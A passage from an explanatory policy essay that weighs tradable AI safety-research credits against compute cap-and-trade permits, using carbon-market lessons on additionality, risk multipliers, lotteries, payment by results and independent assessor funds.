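The greater danger is that sellers would choose short-lived work. Suppose a laboratory can spend 10 units either on testing a model that its developer will retire in a year or on a method that might help for five years. If both earn 10 credits, the laboratory will probably run the tests, because they are more certain to produce something it can show an auditor. A regulator could give more credits to work that lasts, much as PACT gives fewer credits for storage that may fail, but it would have to predict how soon AI developers will change their methods.

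### Why research is harder to trade than carbon

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether it comes from Germany or Cambodia, so it doesn't matter which country cuts its emissions. But which developer does the safety research can matter a great deal. If A spends 8 units looking for dangerous behaviour in its own models, B's models are no safer. B can't reasonably buy credits instead of testing a system that it is about to release, even if the research it pays for is excellent and would not have happened otherwise.

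There is also no good unit of safety research, since papers, hours and benchmark scores are all easy to inflate. Gan's economic model defines a unit of safety knowledge as the amount that reduces the risk of catastrophe by a given proportion. This reduction is the right thing to measure, but nobody can observe it, and the risk in the model is itself an assumption.

Research has one advantage over carbon, which is that many people can use the same result. Suppose 6 of the 8 units of research that B would have added only repeat experiments that A has already published. If B buys A's credits instead, the world loses 2 units of new research, not 8. A specialist laboratory that publishes a good method might also help every developer. This is probably the best argument for letting developers pay others to do research, but it applies only to general findings that others can use.

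Another advantage of computing power is that computers can record how much of it a developer uses. An obligation based on a share of all computing would also grow with the developer, unlike a baseline taken from last year's budget. But these records don't show what the computing was for. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion to Gan's paper, points out that minimum shares depend on how developers classify their computing. Cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, according to Gan, but it is harder to tell whether the customer is trying to make the model safer or more capable. Anthropic doesn't plan its computing by individual task, and its 6 percent figure relied on its best effort to label one week's work.

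The AI Futures Project's answer is to check whether research is public instead of whether it is about safety. A developer that used its safety share to build stronger models would have to pay for the computing and then give the results to its competitors. But developers would keep their most valuable code out of these experiments, which could make the research less relevant to the systems people use. The group would therefore let auditors approve exceptions. It would also start with a minimum safety share of about 5 percent, low enough that little harm would follow if all of it went to capability research.

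Publication would make it harder for B to pass off product development as safety research, but it wouldn't stop A from selling credits for research it had always planned to publish.

Gan also gives a reason to concentrate on classification. In the model, a regulator fixes how a developer divides its computing before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan tried 13 possibilities. In the ten where safety research didn't also advance capability, the risk of catastrophe was at most 0.28 percentage points higher than if the regulator had chosen with full knowledge. In one main version, the gap grew to as much as 5.9 points when safety research might also advance capability, and knowing whether it did would have closed the gap completely. These figures depend on assumed risks and a limited set of rules, but they suggest that a regulator can choose a reasonable split without knowing how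 productive safety research is, and that it has more to lose from not knowing whether the research also speeds up AI.

### The case for trading computing power

Joel Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026), draws a more hopeful lesson from carbon markets. Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, wants governments to cap the computing power that developers can use for high-stakes training runs. Developers would need permits for these runs and could trade them. The safer a developer's practices, according to independent evaluators, the fewer permits it would need:

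permits needed = computing power used × risk multiplier

A run that uses 50 units of computing would need 40 permits with a multiplier of 0.8, and 60 with a multiplier of 1.2. The regulator would audit developers at random and penalize repeat offenders more heavily. Money from auctioning permits could pay for evaluators in countries that lack them.

A cap-and-trade scheme avoids the worst problem with safety credits because the regulator doesn't have to estimate what a developer would have done without the scheme. The regulator still has to judge how risky each training run is. If a careful developer gets a multiplier of 0.8 for precautions it has always taken, it can sell its spare permits to a rival, but total permits still can't exceed the cap. Every developer that does high-stakes training has to take part, so those with poor records can't stay out.

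The multiplier is the weak point. If the cap is 100 permits and every developer has a multiplier of 1, together they can use 100 units of computing. If lenient evaluators give everyone a multiplier of 0.5, they can use 200. That is fine if each unit has become half as dangerous, but otherwise the regulator has in effect doubled the cap by mistake. Developers would have reason to look for lenient evaluators, just as carbon credit sellers have reason to look for lenient auditors.

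Computing power is also an imperfect guide to danger, as Christoph accepts. He warns that developers might split a large training run into pieces to stay under a threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that a system's abilities increasingly come from the software around a model and the computing used to run it, so rules based on training may soon be out of date. Experts also disagree on what to count. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), some would include only a model's initial training, while others would add later improvements and everyday use. Christoph's permits would apply to training, whereas Bornstein and Bedi's *AI Cap-and-Trade* proposes capping only everyday use, for fear that a limit on training would harm research.

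Other plans would set the limit earlier. Larsen and colleagues propose that governments auction tradable permits to build computing capacity and robots, then share the money among citizens. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) argues that this would be harder to evade than a tax on existing machines, because companies would have to buy permits before building anything. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system for checking how data centres use their chips. Operators could quickly add it to existing data centres, and it is designed with agreements between rival countries in mind.

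The market for computing is still immature, however. Cahill's *The Basis of Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reported in August that no American exchange yet traded futures on computing power and that the underlying market was not fully standardised. A regulator could still count chip-hours, but it would have to decide how many hours on an old chip equal one hour on a new chip.

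### Is imperfect pricing better than none?

Christoph argues that "imperfect pricing still outperforms no pricing at all". His main example is the EU's emissions trading system, where regulators at first handed out too many allowances and the price crashed. They later tightened the cap, and he reports that emissions covered by the system have fallen by about 47 percent. Other climate policies surely contributed, but the example shows that regulators can improve a badly designed cap.

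The claim is convincing for caps. If a cap is too generous, companies carry on much as before, and the regulator can tighten it later. The claim is much less convincing for credits, because they replace something that a rule would otherwise require. With an obligation of 10, the imperfect market between A and B leads to 32 units of safety research, while the same rule with no market leads to 40.

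A credit market could even do worse than no rule. Suppose B spends its 2 units mainly to show the public that it cares about safety. If buying credits from a respected developer makes the same impression for less money, B might buy all 10 and stop its own research, which would reduce the total to 30.

Markets can also encourage safety without credits. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) recommends insurance, auditing, purchasing standards and checks by investors. An insurer that charges less for a safer system doesn't need to know whether the developer would have made it safe anyway. But insurers would struggle to price the risk of opaque AI systems, or of a fault in one model that many companies use. The paper doesn't claim markets would be enough on their own.

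### Raising the obligation

The most reliable fix is to set the obligation above what the most careful developer already does. In the example that means at least 30 units, so B would have to do 15 times as much safety research as it would have chosen to. B would strongly oppose this, and some of its objections might be fair.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. The supplier may invest too little in safety because its customers keep part of the benefit. A legal minimum increases its investment, but a strict one cuts profits and might drive the supplier out of the market. The model covers everyday failures such as toxic output or bad advice, but not catastrophes, which could justify a much stricter minimum.

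The AI Futures Project's plan to begin with a low minimum and raise it makes sense for working out definitions and audits. But a regulator should not allow trading while the minimum is low, because that is when careful developers have the largest surpluses to sell. It should wait until the minimum exceeds what the leading developer would do anyway, and keep raising the minimum if that developer's own plans grow.

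### Refusing or discounting old research

If a high obligation is politically impossible, the regulator could refuse to credit any surplus that existed before the scheme began. This would stop A from selling credits for safety research it was already doing. But if A's safety research was going to grow anyway, A would still earn credits for the growth.

Discounting credits is simpler but works badly when surpluses are large. Suppose B needs two credits to replace each unit of its own research. It buys 16 of A's 20 surplus credits and does only 2 units itself, so the total is still 32. At four credits per unit, A's whole surplus replaces 5 units and the total rises to 35. At ten, the total reaches 38. But as with forests, a discount that steep would first drive out the sellers that need the money.

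### Using a lottery to measure additionality

A regulator could learn more by choosing some of the sellers at random. Suppose 40 university laboratories apply to sell credits and 20 win a lottery. Over two years, the winners complete an average of six safety projects each and the losers complete five. The chance to sell credits would then have caused about one in six of the winners' projects. If the gap is much larger among laboratories without other grants, the regulator could limit the next round to those laboratories.

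This would give regulators a fair estimate of what sellers would have done without credits, which the CDM never had. The estimate would still be an average, so it couldn't show which project at any one laboratory happened only because of the credits. The losers might also read the winners' papers and change their own plans, which would make the comparison less reliable.

A lottery wouldn't work for the largest AI developers, because there are too few of them. Choosing projects at random within one developer wouldn't help much either, because the developer could move its own money from the winning projects to the losing ones.

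### Paying for results, and choosing who checks them

Buyers could also pay for a result only after an independent team has reproduced it. They then wouldn't have to count hours or worry about whether people or AI agents did the work. In April 2026, Anthropic had nine AI agents work on a safety research problem for a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the agents closed 97 percent of the performance gap they were given, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. A buyer who paid by result would have rewarded the better solution, regardless of the hours spent.

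Payment by results protects buyers from false claims and failed projects, but a seller could still sell a result it would have produced anyway. This form of payment works best for problems that nobody has a commercial reason to solve, much as carbon credits worked best for gases that nobody had another reason to destroy. It suits companies that can afford to wait for their money, so small laboratories might need part of the payment in advance.

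Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million a year for a top company at 2025 spending levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set standards for assessors and move them to a different company after a fixed period. Assessors could use a protected channel to report any attempt to interfere with their work.

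This is a good remedy for dishonest or timid auditing, especially if the fund also pays a second team to repeat some of the checks, as in Gujarat. It costs little compared with the research, but it does not address additionality.

A fund could also buy the research. B would do its 2 units and pay the fund enough to commission the other 8, much like the donations to nonprofits that the AI Futures Project would allow. If the fund chose work that nobody else would pay for, the total would be 40. If other donors then withdrew 3 units' worth of support from the same laboratories, the total would be 37. The fund would still have to guess which projects needed its money, but it would at least have a reason to try, whereas B only wants the cheapest certificate that the regulator will accept.
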